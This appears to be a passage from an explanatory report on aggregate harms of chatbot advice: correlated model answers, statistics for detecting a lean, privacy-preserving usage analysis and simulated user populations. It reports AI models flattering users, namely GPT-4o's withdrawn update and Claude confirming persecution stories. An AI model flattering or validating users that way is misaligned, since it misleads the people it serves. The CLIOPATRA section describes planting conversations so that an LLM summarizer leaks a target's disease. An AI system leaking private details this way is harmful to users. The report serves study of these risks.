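One objection to all these predictions is that developers don't train models only on AI-assisted text. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey with the same main title as the paper by Perdomo and colleagues, cites a proof that retraining a generative model partly on its own output converges if the generated share is small enough. This result is relevant to model collapse, in which a model that repeatedly learns from generated text loses the rarer kinds of text in its original data. *Retraining Seeks Stable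 Signals* (2026) connects such findings to a broader pattern in how retrained models settle.

The simplified spiral shows that a process can converge without preserving variety. With vague requests (s = 0.5), variety falls to nothing when the AI learns only from assisted work. The next table keeps those requests but adds a share of unaided human work to the training data for every new model.

| Unaided human work in the training data | Eventual variance of AI-assisted work, compared with people's tastes |
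|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 100% | 67% |

The collapse stops if just a tenth of the training data is human, but the work remains far less varied than people's tastes. Even with only human training data, a third of the variance is missing, because the AI fills in what vague requests leave out.

The human work must also be independent of the AI. In the lock-in model, people always have new private evidence, but the beliefs they state already include what the AI told them. Someone who writes every word herself may still repeat an explanation she learned from a chatbot. Text that people wrote without AI is also becoming harder to collect, as Schaeffer and colleagues found when they tried to crowdsource human answers. Developers could keep using text from before 2022, but it contains no later events or ideas.

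## What the six cases share and which statistics reveal them

In all six cases, the harm depends on how the answers given to different people relate to each other, or on what those people then do. But the cases require different measurements, and different organizations hold the data.

| Case | Route to harm | Lowest level of evidence that shows it | Telling statistic | Who holds the data | Harm or only similarity? |
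|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting advice | A lean repeated across many voters | Sample of answers for the lean, votes for the harm | Each party's share of recommendations, compared with what askers already prefer | Chatbot providers, pollsters | A lean in tests, no measured effect on votes |
| Information and opinions | Shared answers, a lean | Sample of answers for narrowness, repeated surveys for convergence | Effective number of claims, change in the spread of opinions | Anyone who can query a model, survey researchers | Narrower answers, no convergence of views |
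| Creative work and code | Shared answers | Sample of answers or finished work | Similarity compared with human work, share of the commonest option | Anyone who can query a model, publishing platforms | Similarity, plus guessable passwords |
| Hiring | A signal that everyone can send, shared errors | Applications linked to outcomes | Link between letter and job performance, share of good applicants rejected everywhere | Job platforms, several employers together | A weaker signal in a real market, shared rejections only in tests |
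| Markets | Trades in the same direction | Advice linked to trades | Correlation of trades beyond what prices and news justify | Brokers, exchanges, providers | Harm in simulations only |
| Self-changing forecasts | Feedback | Experiment that varies the forecast | Change in the outcome per unit of change in the forecast | Whoever controls the forecast | Clicks steered in an experiment, traffic harm in simulations |

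In the clearest loss measured in a real market, cover letters stopped indicating who would do a job well. Researchers could measure this because Freelancer.com's records contain both the letters and the ratings of the finished work. In most of the other cases, different organizations hold the AI outputs and the data on outcomes.

### How many options people really get

Concentration measures how far a few options dominate. If sᵢ is the share of users who receive option i, then

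Concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Concentration is the sum of the squared shares of all the options, which is also the chance that two users picked at random receive the same option. Its inverse is the effective number of options. Ten equally common options have a concentration of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, so they count as 10. If one option has a 55% share and nine others have 5% each, the concentration is 0.3025 + 0.0225 = 0.325, so the ten options count as about 3.1.

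In the Dutch voting test, the two favoured parties came first in about 30% and 25% of answers. Even if the other nine parties mentioned in press reports shared the rest equally, the effective number of parties would be only 5.7. The profiles were spread evenly across the parties, so a perfect adviser would have scored 11.

The entropy-based measure that Wright and colleagues used for claims gives rare options more weight than squared shares do. In the 55% example, it gives an effective count of 5.3 options instead of 3.1. Squared shares suit harms that arise when many people end up with the same option, such as crowded roads or guessable passwords, while entropy suits the loss of rarely heard ideas.

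Either number can mislead on its own. An effective number near 2 may mean two equally common options, or one dominant option and many rare ones, so Schaeffer and colleagues read it together with the share of the most common option. In their data, metaphors for time had an effective number of 6.2 by the entropy measure, but 132 of the 750 answers listed several metaphors. Among the answers that gave only one, the effective number fell to 1.9, and 85% used a river. An analyst has to decide whether to count every metaphor in a list as one the user received.

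### How many independent advisers a crowd contains

Ten opinions are worth less than ten if they tend to be wrong together. The earlier formula for the variance of an average also gives the effective number of independent advisers, M, whose average would vary as much as that of N answers with pairwise correlation ρ:

M = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to small language models answering two-option questions. When the same model answered repeatedly, its errors had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten copies count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent advisers. Errors by different models had a correlation of 0.40, so ten different models count as about 2.2.

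As N grows, M approaches 1/ρ, so copies with a correlation of 0.68 can never count as more than 1.5 advisers, however many there are. Begin and colleagues confirmed this with crowds of 5 to 40 copies, whose effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5. The crowds were also no more accurate than a single copy.

They traced part of the correlation to training on raters' preferences. In one pair of models that differed mainly in this step, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80. Their questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, which may inflate all of these figures.

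### Why readers miss a lean

Suppose a neutral adviser would say yes to half of all users and a chatbot says yes to 51%. The number of answers needed to tell the two apart is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1−p) / d²

Here p is the neutral share (0.5) and d is the lean (0.01). The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no lean, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real lean. The result is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0001, or about 19,600 answers. Reading them at one a minute would take eight working weeks. In a sample of 100, chance alone typically moves the count by five, so the one extra yes caused by the lean would not stand out.

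The number of answers needed to detect a lean is inversely proportional to the square of its size. A lean of five percentage points takes about 780 answers to detect, and a lean of a tenth of a point takes nearly two million.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If answers from the same day have a pairwise correlation of 0.0001, a day's answers carry no more information than 10,000 independent ones, even if the provider collects a billion. That is too few to detect a one-point lean, so the analyst needs answers from several days.

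At this scale, a program has to label the answers, and its mistakes can look like a lean in the answers themselves. A classifier that labels 3% of the noes as yes and 1% of the yeses as no will report 51% yes when the true figure is 50%. Collecting more answers doesn't remove this error. Someone has to check a random sample of the labels by hand and correct for the mistakes.

### How much agreement to expect anyway

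For voting advice, the right baseline depends on who is asking. The two favoured Dutch parties should have come first for about 18% of the evenly spread test profiles. Polls gave the two parties just over a third of the vote, according to torre.news' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning*, so the figure would be higher among real voters. An auditor who applied the 18% baseline to real conversations would wrongly conclude that a fair chatbot was biased.

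The simplest baseline for agreement between models uses only their accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 80% of the time should both be right on 64% of yes/no questions and both wrong on 4%, so they should agree on 68%. But suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, while each gets 60% of the hard ones right. They then agree on every easy question and on 52% of the hard ones (0.6² + 0.4²), or 76% overall. Their errors have a correlation of 0.25, even though the models have nothing in common. The formula above would count ten such models as only 3.1 advisers.

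Jo and colleagues found that accounting for question difficulty removed most of the excess agreement between models. They also proved that for any pattern of agreement, however extreme, some set of assumptions about the questions makes the models look independent. If an analyst lets every question have its own difficulty for every model, no agreement remains to explain. An analyst can therefore find monoculture everywhere by using too simple a baseline, or never find it by using one that is too flexible.

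The choice of models also affects the measured correlation, as Jo and colleagues found with OpenAI's models. They saw the same effect in 40 simple programs of one type that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. These programs looked almost uncorrelated until the researchers added other types of program to the analysis.

Jo and colleagues therefore advise analysts to state in advance which causes of agreement the baseline may account for, to include varied models, and to repeat the analysis with several reasonable baselines, looking for the reason if the results differ. In a set of 451 mostly open models, they found two groups that corresponded more closely to developer and model family than to skill in particular subjects, which they take as a sign of real monoculture.

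Human answers are another baseline. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 open models with volunteers who answered the same 390 prompts in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people. This is better evidence that different models converge than the original Artificial Hivemind study offered, because people answered the same questions.

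The fair comparison is between different models and different people, where the gap is 0.093. But the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers'. Davey and colleagues ruled out length as the explanation for the larger gap between repeated answers from one model and answers from different people, but they did not report the same check for different models. They also found that the smallest models sometimes wrote gibberish in languages other than English. This lowered their similarity scores, so a model can score better on variety because its answers are worse.

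### Agreement because the answer is right

Two accurate models agree mostly because they are both right, and this kind of agreement is desirable. If each is right 90% of the time and they err independently, they are both right on 81% of questions.

Kim and colleagues dealt with this by counting agreement only where both models were wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) applies a similar method to multiple-choice questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but was often outvoted. Fifteen independent models that were each right 80% of the time would have a correct majority on more than 99% of questions.

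This method still needs a baseline for difficulty, because some wrong options are tempting enough to attract people too. It also requires an answer key, which doesn't exist for metaphors, restaurant tips or most political questions.

The correlation alone can't distinguish good agreement from bad, as the market simulations in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* show. The agents acted on shared information whether the commentary they received was generic or misleading, but the misleading commentary cut the share of orders that moved the price towards the true value from 100% to between 42% and 68%, depending on the model.

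Correct answers can also cause harm in aggregate, since the northern road may really be faster until everyone takes it. Excluding correct answers from the count makes sense when the danger is shared error, but it would hide crowding.

### What a complete log leaves out

A provider that could analyse every answer its chatbot ever gave, without exposing anyone's conversations, could measure a lean precisely. It still wouldn't know how many users voted as the chatbot recommended, or how those users differed from other voters. De León and colleagues needed a survey to learn that 84% of Dutch people aged 55 and older thought they were unlikely to ask a chatbot for voting advice, because a log records only the people who did ask. The same information is missing for opinions, purchases and trades. Feedback is even harder to measure, because the log contains the forecast and perhaps the outcome,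 but not what would have happened under a different forecast.

Other harms depend on several providers at once. Suppose ten chatbots have equal numbers of users, and each recommends one restaurant to 55% of them and nine others to 5% each. Every provider calculates an effective number of 3.1. If all ten chatbots favour the same restaurant, the effective number for the whole city is also 3.1, and that restaurant is overcrowded. If each favours a different one, every restaurant gets 10% of the visitors, and the citywide effective number is 10. Distinguishing the two situations requires combining the ten providers' logs.

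Hiring has the same problem on the employers' side. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same type of job. If 20 firms' rankings were random and independent, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm ranked real CVs with a randomly chosen language model, the figure was about 20%, and if all the firms used one model, it would be 75%. In all three cases, each firm's own records would show a 25% interview rate.

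Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so measuring the harm would require many employers' decisions about the same people and an independent judgement of who could do the work. Kim and colleagues note that New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but that few studies have examined correlations between firms.

### Too many alarms

A provider that watches for leans would have to watch many topics. Suppose it tests 1,000 topics with 19,600 answers each, and ten of those topics have a real one-point lean. It will detect about eight of the ten. Each of the other 990 topics has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, so the provider will also get about 50 false alarms, which is roughly six out of every seven alarms.

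The simplest remedy is to test the flagged topics again with fresh answers. About six of the real leans and two or three of the false ones will be flagged again. Another remedy is to require stronger evidence from the start. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the 1.96 in the sample-size formula to about 4.06. Each topic then needs about 60,000 answers, three times as many as before. A large provider can easily collect that many, but an outside auditor with a few hundred volunteers cannot.

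Davey and colleagues compared each of the 23 models with people in each of the 13 languages, which made 299 tests. Without a correction, about 15 tests would have looked significant even if models and people were equally varied. They used the Holm correction, a refinement of the Bonferroni correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/299, the next with 0.05/298 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. After the correction, 271 differences remained significant.

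These corrections deal with chance, but a provider with a great many answers will also find real leans that are too small to matter. With ten million independent answers, a lean of a twentieth of a percentage point is statistically significant. The threshold for an alarm should therefore depend on how large a lean would do damage, which can't be determined from the answers alone. For route advice, that size depends on the roads' spare capacity, and for voting advice, on how many people follow it and how close the election is.

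## Analysing usage without reading users' conversations

Chatbot providers hold the millions of answers needed to detect a slight bias, but the conversations also contain private details about users' illnesses, debts and quarrels. Several companies therefore use language models to sort and count conversations, so that researchers see only totals and short descriptions. The large studies published so far mostly count what people ask for. They don't compare the answers that different users receive to similar questions, although the same tools could do this with little loss of privacy.

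### How Clio works

The best-documented tool is Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, which processes a sample of conversations (Tamkin, McCain et al., *Clio*, 2024). Suppose a user asks Claude how to tell her manager that she is pregnant. A small language model, instructed to leave out names and other private details, answers a set question about the conversation, such as what the user wanted. It might write "advice on telling an employer about a pregnancy". Clio can extract several such attributes, or facets, from each conversation, including its language and length.

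Clio then turns the descriptions into embeddings, the same lists of numbers researchers used to compare stories, and groups similar ones using k-means. K-means picks a set of centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps. A larger model reads a sample of descriptions from each group, along with some from outside it for contrast, and writes a title and a short summary. The model also arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad subjects down to thousands of specific tasks. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

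To protect privacy, Clio instructs the models that write the descriptions and summaries to omit private details. It also drops any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts. Another model then checks the summaries and removes groups that still contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, none of the final groups contained any.

Reviewers compared 200 conversations with Clio's descriptions of them and judged 96% of the descriptions accurate. Tamkin and colleagues then generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 known subjects. Clio matched 94% of them to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. It matched 84% in a similar set about harmful subjects.

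These tests covered only what conversations were about. In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic warns that the accuracy figures don't apply when Claude judges a model's behaviour or a user's feelings. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in each conversation and give it no way to answer "none", it will name one every time. The free-form groups Claude produces also differ between runs on the same data, so Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is and free-form groups only to show what each category contains.

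### An attack on a copy of Clio

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested Clio's privacy on a copy they ran themselves. They added invented medical conversations to a public collection and played an attacker who knows a person's age, gender and one symptom and wants to learn their disease. The attacker plants conversations designed to make the summary reveal the disease.

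When the copy used Claude models, the most successful version of the attack identified the disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for a guess based on the known facts. A more cautious attacker, who named a disease only when a summary revealed it, named one for 17% of targets and was always right. With another company's models, the cautious attacker identified the disease for 65% of targets and made almost no errors. These tests used about 1,000 conversations and left out Clio's final privacy check, but Annamalai and colleagues found separately that such checks miss major leaks. With 100,000 conversations, the cautious attacker succeeded for only 2% of targets when the copy used Claude, despite knowing five symptoms.

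Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It announces a study's dates only afterwards, and the planted conversations would have to be selected at random. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would have to plant about 50,000 to get 50 into the sample, and the target's own conversation would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. For an outside audit, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London the published summaries and two weeks to identify a user. They failed, but the audit did not include an attacker who could plant conversations.

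Annamalai and colleagues object that outside researchers now help design the studies, and that these researchers or their acquaintances may know enough to plan an attack. Their experiment shows that Clio's privacy depends on attacks being difficult, because its filters are imperfect and can all fail on the same conversation. It doesn't show that anyone has exposed a real user.

### What differential privacy guarantees

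Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn, whatever they already know and however many conversations they plant. It requires a procedure M that includes some randomness. Let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one person's record, and let E be any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(x) is in E] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(x′) is in E] + δ

The parameter ε sets the strength of the protection, and δ is a small extra allowance, often zero. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no result is more than 2.7 times as likely with a person's record as without it. If an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that the person's record is in the data, the published result can raise that estimate to at most 23%.

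An analyst can publish a count after adding a random whole number to it. This number may be positive or negative, and each step away from zero makes it less likely by a factor of exp(ε). One person changes the true count by at most one, so their data shifts the probabilities of the published results by at most one step. Every result therefore becomes at most exp(ε) times more or less likely, as the definition requires.

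At ε = 1, this noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Suppose a chatbot says yes to 51,000 of 100,000 users. Sampling error on that count is about 158, so the noise makes practically no difference. But if only three users share a rare problem, the published count could easily be one or five. Even the name of a category can reveal something if only one person belongs to it, so analysts also have to hide categories with small counts.

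The noise grows when the same people contribute to many counts. The next table uses the simplest rule, which divides a total ε of 1 equally among the counts. More refined methods need less noise.

| Counts to which each person can contribute | Standard deviation of the noise in each count |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 7 |
| 52 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 1,414 |

### Urania and the cost of describing rare topics

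Numerical noise can't be added to a sentence, so a differentially private version of Clio needs another way to write summaries. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built such a system, *Urania*, at Google. It groups conversations with a noisy form of k-means and drops groups whose noisy size is too small. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a second model writes the summary from the most common keywords without seeing any conversation.

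The next table shows how many topics Urania recovered, measured against a simplified version of Clio. The total ε is the sum of the ε values used for grouping, group sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list.

| Total ε | Topics recovered |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Even ε = 5, which Liu and colleagues call high privacy, allows a result to be about 150 times as likely with a given conversation in the data as without it. The surviving summaries can also be vague. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the copy of Clio filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under AI-powered applications and open source technology. Language models comparing the two systems' summaries chose Urania's 62–70% of the time, but scored both very low when rating them separately.

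Urania's privacy guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than to each person. If someone has 20 conversations in the data and each has ε = 1, the limit for that person is ε = 20, which is almost no protection. For a simple count, an analyst can fix this by using one conversation per person or by adding 20 times as much noise. The larger noise would have a standard deviation of about 28, still well below the sampling error of 158.

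Google has since used Urania to study what people ask its image generator to make, as *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) describes. Urania suits this kind of question best because popular requests can still be detected despite the noise.

### What the large studies counted

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimates that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming and self-expression made up small shares. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, automated tools sorted the conversations and no researcher read users' messages. These figures help to estimate how many people a slanted answer could reach, but they don't show what guidance people received.

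*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring harm. It used Clio to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

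Many of these cases are not aggregate harm, because a reviewer could object to a single conversation. In some, Claude confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution. Closer to aggregate harm are the cases where users repeatedly asked Claude for romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word. One such message may be harmless, but if thousands of people send similar ones, recipients will learn less about the sender from a thoughtful message, as happened with cover letters. Sharma and colleagues could not test this because privacy rules limited them to judging one transcript at a time.

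In August 2026, Anthropic published the first results from three outside groups in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations. Researchers at Stanford found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half and set the direction in nearly three-quarters. Oxford researchers found that users were more positive when Claude was warm, and that they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is estimating how much time coding agents save. Its early results suggest that newer models save more.

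The Oxford study examines Claude's behaviour, but relates it to the user's mood in the same conversation. Researchers could use the Stanford result to look for homogenization. If work converges where people leave decisions to the assistant, as Burtch suggested for code, they should compare the work in the remaining quarter with the rest.

Clio has already detected patterns that no single conversation reveals. It found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and Anthropic banned them for coordinated abuse, although none of their conversations broke its rules individually. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic also used Clio to group conversations about politics. Its published report on that work covers users who broke the rules, mostly by generating campaign material, but not whether Claude's answers favoured a party.

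### Comparing answers to similar questions

A provider could use the same tools to look for a lean in a chatbot's recommendations. It would start with a list of questions that have several defensible answers, such as whether to rent or buy a home, or which of two similar parties suits a voter. A language model would label the conversations that contain each question and record what the chatbot recommended, with "no recommendation" as one option. The list should stay fixed, because grouping conversations differently each month could look like a change in the answers.

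The provider would then count the recommendations for each question every week and calculate their concentration and lean. These calculations use only the noisy counts, so they reveal nothing more about any user. To limit the noise, the provider could keep one randomly chosen answer from each user per week. With a total ε of 1 for the whole year, each weekly count would have noise of about 74, as in the table above. For a question with 100,000 answers a week, this raises the total error only from 158 to 174.

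For a question with 200 answers a week, sampling error is about 7 and the noise is ten times as large. A provider could therefore monitor advice about a national election this way, but not advice about the local parties in one small town. A single count for the whole year would need far less noise, but it would come too late for the election.

METR's sample covered the periods before and after the release of a new Claude model, and the same design would suit this analysis. If the share of users told to rent jumps on the day of a release, the new model is a likely cause. A gradual change is harder to interpret, because the mix of people asking may have changed. Randomly assigning users to the old or new version would distinguish the model's effect from a change in who is asking.

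Researchers can't check the labels by reading private conversations, so they would need volunteers who agree to share theirs. Public collections are a poor substitute. Some questions that worked when Anthropic's partners tested them on WildChat, where conversations are more casual and creative, produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Using another company's model to label the answers would also help, since a model that labels its own answers may apply the same standard of neutrality that shaped them.

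### When users' approval misled OpenAI

Counting user approval is easier than counting recommendations, but it can mislead. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI explained the following month that its usual tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. It had no pre-release test specifically for flattery. It had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which it believes weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

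The ratings measured whether users liked an answer, and people often like to hear that they are right. Collecting more ratings would have measured their approval more precisely without showing whether the advice was good. Sharma and colleagues found the same problem in Claude's feedback data, where conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Even a model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

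Some of GPT-4o's flattery was obvious in single answers. Milder agreement is harder to see and may not show up in a count of recommendations. Suppose half the people who ask whether to leave their job want to go and half want to stay. After an update, the chatbot goes from supporting each user's inclination 60% of the time to 85%. It still tells half of all users to leave, so the count doesn't change.

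The provider would notice the change only if it kept one count for users who wanted to leave and another for those who wanted to stay. *SHIP* (2026), which introduces a newer differentially private method, points out that earlier work has mostly released separate counts for each attribute. To detect agreement, analysts need counts for combinations of attributes. These counts are smaller, so the noise added for privacy distorts them more.

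### Access for outside researchers

Companies have commercial reasons to keep usage data private. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that this data can reveal a company's customers to its competitors. Outsiders can recruit volunteers instead, as Princeton's researchers did, but this reaches far fewer people.

The studies in Anthropic's pilot were more independent than a company's own publications. The contracts let Anthropic review the work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that could help people break its rules, and the outside researchers could publish unwelcome findings. But Anthropic chose the partners, ran every analysis and decided which results to hand over. It altered or removed less than 5% of the groups in each study, apart from one Oxford question that it withdrew entirely because the question's wording had probably produced misleading descriptions.

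Privacy reviews also made it impractical for the partners to keep revising their questions on real data, as Anthropic's staff do. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run and has not decided how far to expand it. For a study of lean, Anthropic could instead publish a standard set of noisy counts each week. The method would need a single privacy review, with no separate review of each result.

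Standard counts would also make it possible to combine companies' data. If ten providers each publish a count with noise of 1.4, the noise in the total is only about 4.5, and no conversation leaves the company that holds it. The providers would have to use the same questions and labels, or differences between their labelling models could look like differences between their chatbots. They would also have to share the privacy budget, since someone who uses three chatbots, each with ε = 1, has a total ε of 3.

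### Whether monitoring is itself a harm

Users may feel watched even if no person reads their messages, and some may stop asking about an illness or an unpopular opinion. Differential privacy doesn't remove this concern. Liu and colleagues note that it protects only the published results, while the company still collects the conversations and a model still reads them.

Clio can also identify people when its operator changes the settings. For safety investigations, Anthropic runs it without the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic found the network of spam accounts this way. Civil society groups that Tamkin and colleagues consulted raised the question of government access to such data.

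Even perfectly anonymous results can harm a group. A finding that members of a religious minority often ask about leaving their faith could expose all of them to suspicion. Differential privacy would still allow its publication, because no single person's record changes the result much. Anthropic doesn't count conclusions about large groups as a privacy violation, because such conclusions are the purpose of the research. But it says reviewers should consider these risks when they approve a study.

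Some protections make aggregate harm harder to find. Tamkin and colleagues excluded geography from Clio's analyses to reduce the risk of misuse, so those analyses can't show that a chatbot overlooks local parties in particular towns. A study of lean in a chatbot's recommendations needs only the question, the recommendation and sometimes the user's own inclination. But the provider could still use its results, which would measure its influence precisely, to increase a lean as easily as to remove one. If the provider published the counts, outsiders could at least see which it had done.

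## Simulating user populations with language models

Usage analysis can reveal a lean in a model's answers only after people have received them. To look for one before release, a developer can simulate users with language models. Each copy of a model gets the profile of a real or invented person, answers as that person would, and may consult an assistant or talk to other copies. The developer runs the same population with and without the assistant and compares the results. The simulated people's average opinions are fairly close to those of real people, but they resemble each other more than real people do, which is a serious flaw in a test for homogenization.

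### From 25 agents to a million

*Generative Agents* (2023) put 25 simulated people in a small virtual town for two game days and tracked how news spread and who got to know whom. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated social media sites such as X and Reddit with up to a million agents. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), misinformation spread in OASIS, groups polarized and agents showed herd behavior. To reduce computation, OASIS doesn't call a language model for every action, and many agents are inactive at any moment.

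OASIS shows what happens when agents read each other's posts. To study AI advice, the agents also need an assistant to consult.

### Seven rounds with an assistant

In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated groups of people discussing 50 controversial statements, such as that parents should be allowed to genetically modify their unborn children. Each simulated person has a profile with details such as age, education, religion and political leaning. In a mixed group, the central person has two very similar contacts, three less similar ones and one who is very different. In a homogeneous group, the central person has only three contacts, all very similar to them.

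Each simulated person first rates the statement on a five-point scale and gives a short reason. They then hear the rating and reason of a contact, usually someone similar to them, and in most versions the assistant's as well. These go into a memory of the last four interactions, which is included in the prompt when the person rates the statement again. This continues for seven rounds.

The researchers told the assistant to agree with the user, disagree or stay neutral. They also varied what it knew: nothing about the user, the user's profile, or the user's answer. For each statement, they calculated

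Influence = |average final rating without the assistant − average final rating with it|

and averaged this over all the statements and three models (Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3).

In mixed groups, an assistant that disagreed had an influence of 0.123 points when it knew nothing about the user and 0.211 when it knew the user's profile. A neutral assistant had an influence of 0.069 in mixed groups and 0.123 in homogeneous ones. Grisold and Schneider suggest that similar people push each other towards extreme views and that a neutral assistant pulls them back. They present this as a hypothesis to test on real people.

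The smaller figures may be mostly noise. An absolute difference can't be negative, so chance alone produces a positive score. If each average came from 50 independent ratings with a standard deviation of 0.5, two runs without an assistant would typically differ by about 0.08 points. Comparing two such runs would show how much of the 0.069 is due to chance. The increase from 0.123 to 0.211 is more convincing because noise should affect both figures about equally.

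The measure also does not detect changes in how varied opinions are. If half a population rates a statement 1 and the other half rates it 5, and an assistant brings everyone to 3, the measured influence is zero even though all disagreement has disappeared.

Other results can follow from the simulation's rules. Tamai and Dan (2026), in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, simulated 20 students who could take their worries to a chatbot, while a second language model judged how each consultation affected them. In all ten classrooms tested, students with a chatbot that affirmed whatever they said ended up less self-reliant than students without one. But the rules partly produced this result, because they raised a student's self-reliance after every worry handled without AI. The original study's main finding, that the affirming chatbot reduced stress, reversed when Tamai and Dan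 reduced the effect of each consultation.

### How closely simulated people match real ones

The best-known validation, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), uses two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The researchers had a language model play each person and predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the first version of the study, the model predicted participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants repeated them two weeks later.

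In a revision from November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 simulated the participants. Given only demographic details, it predicted 60.4% of answers correctly, barely more than the 59.3% it would have got by always choosing the most common answer. With the interviews and other survey answers, it reached 72.8%. When asked again, the participants repeated 79.5% of their answers.

Peng and colleagues ran a harder test. They built "digital twins" of real people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then ran both the people and their twins through 19 new studies measuring 164 outcomes. The table separates three kinds of accuracy, since twins can have one without the others.

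| | Park and colleagues, demographics only | Park and colleagues, interviews and surveys | Peng and colleagues, digital twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 60.4% of answers correct | 72.8% of answers correct | Correlation of 0.20 with the real person |
| Averages (typical error in standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Spread (compared with real people) | 70% | 87% | Too small for 154 of 164 outcomes |

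The twins answered more like the same model with no personal information than like the people they represented. Peng and colleagues estimate that the twins were about as accurate on average outcomes as a sample of ten real people. Adding more twins would not help much, because copies of one model share its errors.

Simulated people also hold opinions that are too consistent with one another. In the study by Park and colleagues, the average strength of the correlation between two survey answers was 0.12 among participants, 0.36 among agents given demographic profiles and 0.21 among agents given interviews and surveys.

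Training may partly explain the missing variety in simulated surveys. *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* (2026) notes that standard training favours the most probable continuation of a text. Later training on human preferences can narrow a model's output further, but *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cautions that this narrowing doesn't prove preference training caused the missing variety. Newer models don't necessarily preserve more variety. Park and colleagues found that the older GPT-4o lost little spread in demographic simulations.

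### Realistic answers, wrong reactions

A simulation of AI advice has to predict how people react to the assistant, and simulated people with realistic opinions can still react unrealistically. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw messages about climate change. Three language models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions did. But the language models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 4.4 for the regressions.

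The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the regressions were trained on real participants' data, while the language models were small and older. Li and Ji's second result is harder to dismiss. Showing the models examples of similar people's answers made the predicted answers more realistic, but it made the estimated effects worse in eight of nine cases. A developer who matches a simulation more closely to opinion surveys could therefore make it worse at predicting what an assistant will do.

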